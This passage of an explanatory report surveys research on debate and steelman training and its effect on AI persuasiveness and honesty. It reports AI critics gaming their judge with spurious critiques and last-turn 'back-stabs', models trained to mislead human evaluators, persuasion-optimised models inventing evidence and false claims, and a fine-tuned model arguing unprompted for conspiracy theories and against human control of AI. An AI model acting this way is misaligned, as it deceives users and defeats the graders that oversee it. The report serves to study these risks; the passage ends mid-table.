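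Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They accept that the critic may lie, because a deployed system would keep only the solver's first answer. But the solver and critic are the same model, so discarding the critic's words doesn't undo the effect of that training on the weights. A model that has practised bluffing in critiques may be more likely to bluff elsewhere. Kenton and colleagues didn't test for this, and list the effect of debate training on persuasion and deception as future work.

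The researchers also tested whether a critic could learn to argue for the truth. In one version, they rewarded the critic for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In another, they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, and it improved only slowly. They don't know why, but suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to persuade. A model that can recognise the truth doesn't automatically learn to convince someone of it.

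### Critics that learned to object to everything

Critics behaved much worse in a smaller experiment by Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026), reported in *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*. They trained a 30-billion-weight Qwen model on maths problems, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. In one version the critic spoke once, and in the other the solver replied and the critic then had the last word.

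In both versions, the solver became more accurate and did better than a solver trained without a critic. But in the longer version, the judge's verdicts got much worse after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because the judge began to reject correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotive language, a strategy Wells and colleagues call the spurious critique. It had also learned to agree with the solver at first and then attack in its final turn, when the solver could no longer answer, which they call the back-stab.

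The solver could probably improve while the judge got worse because the training algorithm compares each solution's reward with the average for other attempts at the same problem. Suppose the judge first accepts 60% of correct solutions and 30% of incorrect ones, and after the critic's attacks accepts only 20% and 5%. The judge now wrongly rejects most correct solutions, but they still get a higher reward on average than incorrect ones, so training still favours them.

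Wells and colleagues blame the rules of their debate. The critic always gained by persuading the judge that the solution was wrong, was never rewarded for honesty, and spoke last. They suggest penalising the critic when the solver can show that an objection is spurious, or having both sides give their closing statements at the same time. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from their results, which come from one random seed and from prompts refined more for debate than for the comparison without a critic.

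DeepMind's critic had the same incentive and also spoke last, so these features can't fully explain why DeepMind's judge held up better. Kenton and colleagues think the Qwen model had little left to learn about the maths, which led Wells's team to restrict its reasoning. The judge was also much smaller. Length may have contributed too, because each turn could run to 768 tokens (word fragments), or more than 500 words, while DeepMind's critic was limited to 150.

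The teams also disagree about whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found that an untrained critic was no better than none, and concluded that solver and critic have to train together. Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, got a different result on ten programming questions, using selection instead of training. Selecting the solutions a judge rated highest lowered accuracy when the judge saw only the solution, but raised it when the judge also saw a critique. Selecting the most convincing critiques as well added little. If this holds up in training, a developer could use a critic to restrain a steelmanning model without teaching any model to attack.

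### What an opponent can check in a steelman

Grading a steelman on its own is a form of consultancy, the set-up in which more persuasive models made Khan's judges less accurate. Someone reading the finished steelman is in much the same position as the grader. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is judging a consultancy. It also cites research in which many of the judges' mistakes happened because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

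An opposing critic could correct some of this. If a case against rent control claims that construction collapsed after a city capped rents, the critic can produce the construction figures for the judge to check. The critic can also point out that the figures leave out buildings exempt from the cap. Training with such a critic would probably discourage invented statistics and the most misleading omissions, much as the critic in DeepMind's experiment discouraged the solver's tricks.

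But suppose both sides accept all the figures and disagree about whether a tenant's security matters more than a newcomer's chance of finding a flat. However finely they divide this dispute, they never reach a claim that the judge can check, as it could check a single number. The judge has to decide by its own values, so the reward goes to whichever argument appeals to those values. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that without an objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from flattery or from arguments that only sound plausible. In 2018, Irving and colleagues similarly thought someone could reasonably believe that debate works for telling a picture of a cat from one of a dog, but doubt that it works for moral questions.

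Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, recommend using debate only where the critic is better than the judge at telling good answers from bad, which a developer can measure on a small sample with known answers. No such sample exists for a conflict of values. Letting the models choose which side to argue may not help either, since *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that on subjective questions models tended to favour the judge's position.

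An opponent could still argue about whether the steelman is faithful. Rent control is contested, but whether its supporters would accept a paragraph as their own case is a factual question, and a developer can answer it by asking them.

### Whether debate training changes people's minds

No published study appears to have measured whether debate training makes a model better at changing ordinary people's opinions. Arnesen, Kenton and Wells all used models as judges. Khan's study used human judges, but it didn't train the debaters, and the judges chose between answers about a story in which they had no stake. Winning a debate also doesn't require changing the judge's opinion much, because a debater only has to be slightly more convincing than its opponent.

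*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the nearest test with human judges, though its models trained without an opponent. The models went through standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and people then had between three and ten minutes to judge whether a model's answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing these people, but not better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% for questions about stories and by 18.3% for programming tasks. Nobody intended to train the models to mislead, so a steelman reward based on human approval could have the same effect.

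People have some defence against false claims. Debate's proponents hope that arguing for the truth gives a persuader an advantage. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this and found a smaller advantage for language models than for human persuaders. One explanation it offers is that the models were more persuasive in general, in which case the advantage could shrink further as models improve.

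Debate training might increase a model's effect on people more than consultancy training does, even though it is better for accuracy. Arnesen's debaters learned to present more evidence, which was the approach that worked best on people in Hackenburg's experiments. Their methods also worked on a judge they hadn't trained with. The consultants mostly learned to repeat themselves and to exploit one judge, which may have little effect on a human reader. If so, adding an opponent to steelman training would make the model's cases more honest but also raise *e₁*, its effect on people when it tries to persuade them.

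## What happens when AI argues both sides of a contested question

A commercial chatbot will argue either side of a question without debate training. Several recent experiments used such models as advocates and measured how well they argued and whether their audiences ended up closer to the truth.

### Arguing against its own view

A model that steelmans on request will often have to argue for a position it would reject if asked for its opinion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) examines how this affects the model's arguments. The researchers gave o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions without agreed answers, mostly moral dilemmas such as whether a scientist should keep working on an invention that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Each model had to take a side five times per question, and the researchers counted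 its most common answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which at least one model changed its answer, which left 145. Having a view here means little more than answering consistently, and Carro and colleagues describe their method as relatively weak.

The models then debated each other in every possible pairing and argued both sides of each question, in three turns of about 200 words. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a less capable model, picked the winners. Carro and colleagues converted the results into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players, in which the gap between two ratings *E* gives the chance of winning:

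P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400))

o3 had a rating of 111 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a rating of 13, which gave o3 about a 64% chance of winning when the two met. The researchers then rated each model separately for arguing for its own view and for arguing against it. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own view. In a version where the second speaker could read the first speaker's argument before replying, Claude Sonnet 4 was almost level with o3 when each defended its own view, although its overall rating was about 100 points lower. When models argued without an opponent, they also won more often arguing for their own view than against it.

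The quality ratings, by contrast, favored arguments against a model's own view. GPT-5-chat compared them with the same model's arguments for its view on the same question, without being told which was which, and preferred them for their relevance, clarity and use of evidence. The differences were far too large to be due to chance. The arguments against the model's view also attacked the opponent more.

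So the better-made arguments tended to lose. Carro and colleagues suggest that models may resemble people, who find lying difficult and tend to tell longer, more elaborate stories when they lie, but the researchers doubt how far the comparison holds. A simpler explanation may be that a model's own view was often the easier side to defend. This would be true if many of the questions were like the one that asks whether a judge should take a large bribe to let a defendant go. Arguing against the bribe takes little evidence or ingenuity, while arguing for it takes much more of both and will probably still fail. Haiku also seems to have favored particular sides, because it chose the same side of a question in 78% to 86% of its decisions, depending on the format, whichever models were arguing.

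This result is only mildly reassuring about steelman training. If graders reward clarity and evidence, and these qualities don't win debates, then training on the graders' scores might not make a model persuasive. But GPT-5-chat compared cases for opposing sides, while a steelman grader would compare two cases for the same side. Hackenburg's experiments on people suggest that, in such a comparison, the case with better evidence could easily be the more persuasive one.

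Human ratings of persuasiveness have also differed from formal scoring of arguments. In *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) ran 192 debates between 13 students and nine AI set-ups about British government policy on healthcare, immigration and welfare. When members of the public compared excerpts, the AI set-ups took the top nine places for persuasiveness. The researchers also scored the debates by formal rules, under which a debater lost by conceding the opponent's main claim or withdrawing their own. Under these rules, a student who had ranked 15th for persuasiveness came first, and the AI set-up that had ranked first for persuasiveness came 13th.

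The results don't show that the students argued better. The rules reward debaters who don't concede, and each AI debater effectively decided for itself whether it had conceded. The raters also reported only which speaker seemed more persuasive, and nobody measured whether the raters' own opinions had changed.

### One adviser or two on COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hearing both sides helps people who already have strong beliefs. Of the 68 participants, all in the United States, half had mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines didn't work. Participants judged whether specific claims were true, for example that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. The claims came from a collection that experts had checked against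 scientific papers.

In each session, a participant answered a question and rated their confidence, spent three rounds with GPT-4o, and then answered again. As in Khan's study, the model either debated a copy of itself or acted as a single adviser (consultancy), which was wrong about half the time. Participants could ask questions in both formats. The researchers gave GPT-4o both accurate and misleading web sources to cite, and told it that its main aim was to win, "not absolute honesty".

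Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser changed little, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Sceptics and people with mainstream views both gained about seven points from debate. With the single adviser, sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3%, but people with mainstream views fell from 63.4% to 55.9%. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was therefore 15.2 points for the mainstream group and 4.7 points for the sceptics, though the sceptics' 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

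The participants' confidence also became more reliable after a debate and less reliable after hearing a single adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between how sure people were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231. The single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, and people would have scored 0.25 if they had always said they were 50% sure.

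Practice and selection may explain some of debate's advantage over the single adviser. All the participants did their consultancy sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully. The 448 sessions of each kind also came from a small number of people, who each did several.

Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI models as judges. A single adviser helped these judges when it was right and misled them badly when it was wrong, while debate gave steadier results.

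### A test on unfamiliar science

Several of the researchers behind the 2025 debates ran a larger experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026). They tested 507 people in five set-ups, with one session per person. The researchers wrote 100 pairs, each with one true and one false statement, about ten developments in science and technology that most people know little about. Participants chose the statement they believed from a pair, then either read Claude Opus 4.5 debating itself or talked to it as a single adviser. In most set-ups, they then chose again from the same pair.

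In one pair of statements about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research into them and then concluded that they weren't viable. The model defending the false statement had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. It answered talk of a ban with "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," and its opponent brought up Concorde.

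Among the 92 people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 who had a single adviser, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet average confidence rose more with the single adviser, from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, than with the debate, from 58 to 68. In another set-up, people discussed the question with each other after reading a debate. The discussion raised their confidence by another five points without making them more accurate.

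The 16-point gain probably overstates the benefit of debate. People in that group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of them might have improved on a second try anyway. To test whether the benefit carried over, another group answered about a different pair of statements on the same topic after the debate. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, which could be chance. Carro and colleagues also wrote the statements themselves, without having experts check them.

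Among people who started with a mistaken picture of the topic, for instance that supersonic aircraft had never existed, debate raised accuracy from 20% to 44%, a large improvement but still worse than guessing. Few people have strong feelings about these subjects. Someone whose beliefs about a topic are part of their politics may be harder to correct, although Rahman's sceptics did gain from debate.

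### What the second side adds

A single adviser can be right or wrong, and the average doesn't show how much this matters. The table shows the share of Rahman's participants who ended with the right answer, grouped by how they started. The figures for debate are calculated from the number of people who changed their answers.

| What the participant heard | Right at the start | Wrong at the start |
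|---|---|---|
| One adviser arguing for the truth | 90% | 75% |
| One adviser arguing for the falsehood | 49% | 19% |
| Debate | 85% | 45% |

Participants did best when they heard only the true side, but they had no way of knowing which side that was. Debate helped them less than a good adviser did, but it protected them against a bad one. People who started with the right answer were almost as likely to keep it after a debate as after hearing an adviser who agreed with them, whereas a lone adviser arguing for the falsehood persuaded half of them to abandon it.

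Across all participants, an adviser who was right raised accuracy from 62% to 84%, and one who was wrong lowered it from 61% to 37%. At these rates, a single adviser would need to be right about 70% of the time to do as well as a debate. A trustworthy reference source might be right that often on factual questions, but a chatbot can't be expected to be when the user picks which side it argues.

The results from Carro's 2026 experiment look similar. Of the 41 people who had the right answer before hearing a single adviser, 18 (44%) gave it up. Only 4 of 38 (11%) did so after a debate. People who started out wrong corrected themselves about as often in both conditions, at 41% with a single adviser and 35% with a debate. In Rahman's study, those rates were 46% and 45%. So compared with a single adviser who might be on either side, a debate mainly helps people who were already right keep their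 answer.

Adding the second side also made the AI less persuasive overall. Rahman's participants changed their answers in 37% of sessions with a single adviser and 26% of debates, and Carro's did so in 43% of single-adviser sessions and 25% of debates. In both studies, just under half of the changes after a single adviser were towards the truth, compared with 63% of the changes after a debate in Rahman's study and 83% in Carro's. This is fairly good evidence that presenting both cases can reduce a model's influence while keeping much of its ability to move people towards the truth.

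### AI judges don't reliably get the same protection

AI models often do the grading in training, so it matters whether hearing both sides helps them too. Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to several models. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that drop could be due to chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

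Gemma's errors were largely due to the order of the arguments. It chose the true statement 68% of the time when the argument for it came first, and 27% of the time when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 didn't show this bias. In the 2025 debates, Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second speaker when that speaker could answer the first. A developer who uses an AI judge to compare two cases would need to present them in both orders and check that the verdict stays the same.

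The larger models usually knew the facts already, which left debate little room to help. The researchers therefore also told the models to hold a particular belief about each topic, true or false, and to revise it if the arguments were good enough. Claude Sonnet 4 reacted to debate in the opposite way from people:

| Belief given to Claude Sonnet 4 | Before and after one adviser | Before and after debate |
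|---|---|---|
| True | 92% → 75% | 91% → 93% |
| False | 11% → 21% | 13% → 8% |

A single adviser pulled the model towards whichever side the adviser argued, so accuracy moved towards 50%. In a debate, the model could always find an argument that fitted the belief it had been given, and it became slightly more attached to that belief. It may only have been playing its assigned role, since the instructions to hold a belief and to revise it conflict. Other models behaved differently. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a false belief, its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% after a debate. The results are too mixed for a developer to assume that showing an AI grader both sides will make it fair.

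### If the user asks for only one side

Someone who asks a chatbot for the best case for a view is choosing to hear a single adviser. Rahman's results roughly indicate what happens next, which depends on whether the case supports or opposes the person's existing view.

When the adviser argued for the participant's own answer, accuracy barely changed, from 60.0% to 61.3%. A user who asks for the best case for their own side will probably come away with much the same view and perhaps more certainty. When the adviser argued against the participant's answer, which is closer to what Mill recommended because the person hears the best case against their own opinion, accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Three-quarters of the people who started out wrong changed their minds, but more people had started out right, and about half of those abandoned the correct answer. An open-minded user who asks only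 for the other side's case may be the most exposed to a persuasive falsehood.

Even-handedness doesn't solve this, because each user still hears only one side. Rahman's single advisers argued for true and false answers about equally often. The share of people who agreed with them rose from 50% to 73%, while average accuracy stayed about the same.

An honest steelman should do less damage than these advisers did. Rahman's model had misleading sources to cite and instructions to prioritize winning, and Carro's had to defend statements that contradicted what it had learned. People who ask for one side may also discount it or look for opposing arguments, but neither experiment measured this.

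The obvious remedy is to add the opposing case or offer to write it, but it's uncertain how much of the benefit would remain. In both experiments, the two sides answered each other over three rounds, whereas a chatbot that writes two separate steelmen may leave the strongest point on each side unanswered. Arnesen's AI judges got most of the benefit from reading two cases that didn't respond to each other, but nobody has checked whether the same is true of the people in these studies. Those people also heard both sides in one sitting, so we don't know whether the opposing case would help as much if it came a week after the first.

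The benefit is also easiest to show for claims that are true or false, but much of the dispute over rent control is about values. Carro and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Shi and colleagues in which people read a debate between several AI personas on controversial issues. The debate shifted their beliefs no more than ordinary search results did, but it gave some protection to people who strongly tended to favour what they already believed.

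## Whether practice at one-sided argument makes a model argue unasked

The models in these experiments argued a side because they were told to, so we can't tell from the results whether practice at one-sided argument makes a model argue unasked, which would raise *a*, the attempt rate. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing this in *Emergent Persuasion*. They fine-tuned a small model on arguments for and against a range of policies. Afterwards, without being told to persuade, it argued for conspiracy theories more than twice as often as before.

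### Counting attempts to persuade

Chang and colleagues adapted a test called the Attempt to Persuade Evaluation (APE), which Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) introduced in *It's the Thought that Counts*. APE has 600 claims, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions (cats are better than dogs), controversial issues, conspiracy theories, claims that would undermine human control of AI, and calls for plainly harmful acts such as violent crimes. For each claim, the test runs as follows:

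1. GPT-4o plays a user who doubts the claim, with a belief between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale, and writes an opening message.
2. The model under test, which has instructions to persuade the user that the claim is right, replies.
3. GPT-4o, now acting as evaluator, decides whether the reply contains any attempt to persuade the user of the claim. Another model checks for refusals.

The conversation normally lasts three rounds, and the score doesn't depend on whether the simulated user changes its mind. When three researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, the evaluator's verdict matched their majority verdict 84% of the time. On harmless facts, though, the researchers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, presumably because it is hard to say whether correcting someone counts as persuading them.

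In its original form, APE measures whether a model will try to persuade when told to. GPT-4o tried to persuade users towards 59 of the 100 plainly harmful acts, though it refused every direct request for help with them. In March 2026, a separate implementation in Inspect Evals roughly reproduced the published results for three models.

Newer models vary widely. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) found in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never argued for the plainly harmful acts, while Gemini 3 Pro usually did. Since Anthropic wants Claude to argue for most political views on request, the result for Opus 4.5 suggests that a developer can train a model to do this without making it willing to argue for whatever a user requests. The result doesn't show how often Claude argues when nobody has asked.

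### Removing the instruction

Chang and colleagues kept the claims and the skeptical user but removed the instruction to persuade. In the new prompt, they told the model to "consider the statement", explained that a person had given their view of it, and asked for a response "accordingly". They then recorded how often the model argued for the claim in its first reply.

The model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. Even before any extra training, it counted as trying to persuade on 91% of the harmless facts and 78% of the controversial claims. The figure for facts is high because a model that corrects someone who doubts a true fact is arguing for that fact.

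The Qwen model was counted as arguing for 78 of the 100 controversial claims. Those claims cover only 50 issues, with one claim on each side, such as that life begins at conception and that life begins at birth. A model that always took the same side of an issue could argue for at most 50 claims, so the Qwen model must have argued for both sides of at least 28 issues, depending on which side the user doubted. Yet Chang and colleagues describe its typical replies as balanced. The evaluator probably counted many replies that simply gave a doubter the other side's reasons, as a good steelman would. The test therefore doesn't reliably distinguish explaining the opposing view from urging it.

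The evaluator's instructions may have added to this. In the original test, they begin with the statement that the assistant "has been tasked with persuading a user". Chang and colleagues kept APE's evaluation method, and if they also kept that sentence, it could have made the evaluator more likely to see persuasion attempts. Neither problem rules out comparing the same model before and after training, but both make the absolute rates hard to interpret.

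### Arguments for both sides of 28 topics

The training data came from an Anthropic study, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024). Anthropic chose 28 topics on which it expected few people to have firm views, such as the moderation of online content and ethical rules for space exploration. It wrote one supporting and one opposing claim for each topic, 56 in all, so a model trained on the data practises arguing both sides of every topic.

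People and five Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim. The human writers knew that the most persuasive of them would earn a bonus. The models used four prompts: win over someone undecided or opposed, write like an expert in rhetoric, rely on logical reasoning, or make up facts and sources if that would be more convincing. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. Claude 3 Opus, the most persuasive of the models, did about as well as the human writers, and the prompt that allowed made-up facts and sources worked best overall.

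Chang and colleagues removed the 280 arguments written with permission to make things up (one per claim from each of the five models), which left 1,014, or about 18 per claim. They describe the remaining arguments as factual, but they seem to have sorted them by prompt without checking their content. Some errors and inventions probably remain, particularly from the older models.

Like steelman training, the data cover both sides, but the writers were trying to change a reader's mind rather than satisfy people who already held the view. A chatbot developer would probably also use a different format. Chang and colleagues trained the model to respond to a bare claim, such as that emotional AI companions should be regulated, with an argument for it. No example contained a request for an argument or showed the model answering an ordinary question.

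### What changed after training

Chang and colleagues also trained a second copy of the model on answers in the voice of a stereotypically evil character. These were the shares of first replies that argued for the claim:

| Kind of claim | Before training | After training on arguments | After training on evil answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless facts | 91% | 93% | 6% |
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% | 29% |
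| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% | 30% |
| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% | 70% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% | 59% |
| Plainly harmful acts | 0% | 4% | 82% |

Training on arguments raised the average across the six categories from 46% to 56%. With 100 claims in each category, the increase for conspiracy theories is far too large to be chance. The increase for harmless opinions is borderline. The increases for human control and plainly harmful acts could be chance, by a simple comparison of proportions. The four harmful cases are still unpleasant. In a published example, the user condemned a violent crime and the model disagreed, suggesting such acts might sometimes be necessary.

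The evil-trained copy mostly stopped defending facts and began defending cruelty. The copy trained on arguments defended facts as often as before and argued more often for almost everything else, so it seems to have become more argumentative without becoming generally malicious.

Covering both sides of every topic did not prevent this. The balanced data may still have kept the model from leaning towards one side, but Chang and colleagues didn't measure that. Their result does make it less likely that balance alone would keep the attempt rate down.

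The rate for controversial issues stayed flat, but the model's behaviour may still have changed a great deal. The evaluator counted only arguments for the claim, so a reply arguing against it scored the same as a neutral one. Chang and colleagues observed that the trained model often took a firm stance for or against a claim where the original model had presented several perspectives. The score could stay at 77% if some balanced replies became arguments for the claim and others became arguments against it.

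They also tried to induce persuasion by steering the model instead of training it. Steering adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes. Patterns for evil, flattery and making things up did not consistently change the attempt rate, and neither did one derived from 36 pairs of replies with and without persuasion attempts. In these experiments, only changes to the model's weights made a large difference.

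### A habit of arguing, or a response to claims

The model may have learned only to argue for any claim it sees. In training, every claim was followed by an argument in its favour, and the test prompt also contained a claim. If this explains the result, a tenant who asks "what does rent control do?" would get the same answer as before training, because a question isn't a claim. But the published replies don't fit this explanation perfectly, because they respond to the user's objections and disagree with them, which no training example did.

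Alternatively, the training may have weakened some of the caution the model learned during post-training, regardless of what the new examples contained. That caution had probably been keeping the attempt rate low on conspiracy theories. Such caution can be fragile. When Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o with a method designed to remove its safeguards, its refusal rates on the plainly harmful topics fell from 9–39% to 0–2%. Chang's training was not designed to remove safeguards, so any loss of caution would have been a side effect.

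The explanation that matters most for steelmanning is that the model acquired a general habit of advocacy. To separate it from the others, a researcher could train four copies of the same model on the same topics, with answers of similar length from the same writers:

| | One-sided case | Neutral explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare claim** | Copy A | Copy B |
| **Explicit request** | Copy C | Copy D |

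Copy A would repeat Chang's training. Copy C would learn from the same arguments, each preceded by a request such as "write the best case for regulating AI companions", which is much closer to how a developer would train steelmanning. Copies B and D would learn to explain the dispute neutrally. The researcher would then test all four on bare claims and on ordinary questions, count arguments in both directions, and have people check the counts.

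If the model had only learned to answer claims with arguments, copy A would argue more when given a claim but not when asked a question, and copy C would hardly change. If fine-tuning itself had removed the model's caution, all four copies would argue more. If the model had learned a general habit of arguing, copies A and C would argue more even in reply to ordinary questions, while B and D would stay about the same. More than one of these effects could occur at once, so the sizes of the changes would matter too. The experiment would also need several training runs per copy, since Chang and colleagues reported results from a single random seed.

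This would take little computing power with a small model. Chang's longest runs took about four hours on one graphics processor. Testing a larger model would take more, but it would also be more informative, because a model with 7 billion weights may be easier to make one-sided than a commercial chatbot extensively trained to be even-handed. No one appears to have published a replication of the study or a version with a larger model.

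Even if steelman training does make a model argue unasked, the habit might not change many opinions. Chang's study used simulated users and counted attempts to persuade regardless of their quality. The invented model from the start tries to persuade in 2% of conversations and has an average effect of 0.65 points. If steelman training doubled its attempt rate to 4% and changed nothing else, the average would be 0.04 × 8 + 0.96 × 0.5 = 0.80 points. The increase is modest, but it would come entirely from conversations in which the user hadn't asked for an argument and might not recognise one.

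### Training models to win customers and votes

Chang's model imitated other writers' arguments. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) instead had an audience pick the training examples. They trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news stories. The models wrote every message on request, so the experiment doesn't measure the attempt rate. It is evidence about whether graders who choose the more convincing text also choose the less honest one.

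The model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or story. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini from short character descriptions, commented on both and chose one. El and Zou then fine-tuned the model on the message that most of them chose. In a second version, called text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. After training, GPT-4o checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for false claims and other problems.

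These were the results with text feedback:

| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Messages with false or misleading claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

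False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. The simulated customers couldn't check the claims, so making up an appealing detail could help a pitch with little risk.

El and Zou's summary sounds more dramatic because it gives relative changes. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% gain in social media engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The 14.0% increase amounts to about three extra misleading pitches in a thousand, but the social media increase is substantial, from 17 false posts to roughly 49. In the election figures, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the rise in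 disinformation from Qwen, a different model.

The results also depended on the audience. El and Zou measured five kinds of harmful content, including populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour, for both models and both training methods, which gave 20 measures. With the original audience, 18 of them rose. When they described the simulated people by age, income and similar facts instead of by character, 13 rose, and false claims in election messages did not increase on average. Misleading sales claims and populist rhetoric rose with both audiences.

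In one test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product description in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the 55.9% among simulated customers. El and Zou didn't test election messages on real people, and a simulated audience may be less reliable for those. In its 2024 study, Anthropic found that models' ratings of persuasiveness didn't correlate well with people's. El and Zou point out that real users could draw on outside knowledge and penalise an invented claim.

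### Related experiments in 2026

No one appears to have directly replicated El and Zou's experiment either, but several later studies examine similar questions. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) describes a simulated market in which AI agents traded with one another without being trained or prompted to deceive. A classifier still flagged 12.6% of their 2,583 emails as misaligned, mostly for false factual claims. So if a sales agent is dishonest after competitive training, that isn't evidence that the training made it dishonest, unless someone also measured its honesty before the training.

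*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compares deception rates before and after training. One model deceived in 21% of cases before training, 23% to 25% after training that favoured the business, and 17% to 18% after training that favoured honesty. The effect is small in both directions, and the researchers treat the results as showing a direction rather than as firm confirmation.

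*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the closest follow-up to El and Zou, reports a much larger change from reinforcement learning. The study used criminal cases heard at the Old Bailey in London between 1674 and 1913, each with a fixed list of evidence that made fabrications easier to identify. A small Qwen model acted as prosecutor, and a larger one, as juror, estimated the probability of convicting after each of three rounds. The prosecutor's reward was the total increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for using the right format.

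When the simulated juror started at 10%, training raised the average gain of a prosecutor with 4 billion weights from 49 to 86 percentage points. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six. The prosecutors also began using lines such as "I urge you to update your belief", which may work on a language model that has to report a number but would probably have little effect on a human juror. Some of the gain therefore probably came from exploiting the simulated juror.

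Logical appeals, like invention, were associated with larger gains, so the prosecutors could in principle have improved by reasoning better. But the reward depended only on the juror's final estimate, so an invented witness statement could be rewarded as much as a sound inference. Not every invention was a deliberate lie. When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether invented claims were true, versions from later in training were worse at recognising them as false. Combining guidance on acceptable methods with penalties for bad ones balanced persuasion and honesty better than either did alone.

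The contrast with El and Zou's smaller increases fits Hackenburg's experiments, where a reward model changed persuasion more than imitation did, but the tasks and measures differ too much for a close comparison. It suggests that developers who train a model to steelman by rewarding convincing cases should worry more about invented evidence than those who train it on good examples, especially if the graders can't check sources.

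Wei and colleagues also tested the trained prosecutors on two tasks that weren't part of their training: persuading a buyer to view a house and persuading a patient to follow nutrition advice. The models invented substantially more in both, and the number of inventions more than doubled for the prosecutor with 8 billion weights. They were still told to persuade, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same habits would appear in a conversation where nobody had asked for an argument.

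## Whether requiring accuracy limits persuasion towards false beliefs

The prosecutors in Wei's experiment became more persuasive partly by inventing evidence, and in Hackenburg's experiments accuracy tended to fall where persuasion rose. An obvious safeguard is to let a model argue for any view as long as its claims are accurate. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested such a rule on people in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using conspiracy theories, most of which are false.

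### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

In four experiments, 3,996 American adults each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue. A model then argued for or against the theory in a conversation where participants sent four or five messages on average. Afterwards, participants rated the theory again. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

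In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o that it must always use accurate and truthful arguments. In three others, they told the models to make the most compelling case they could and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Experiment | Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
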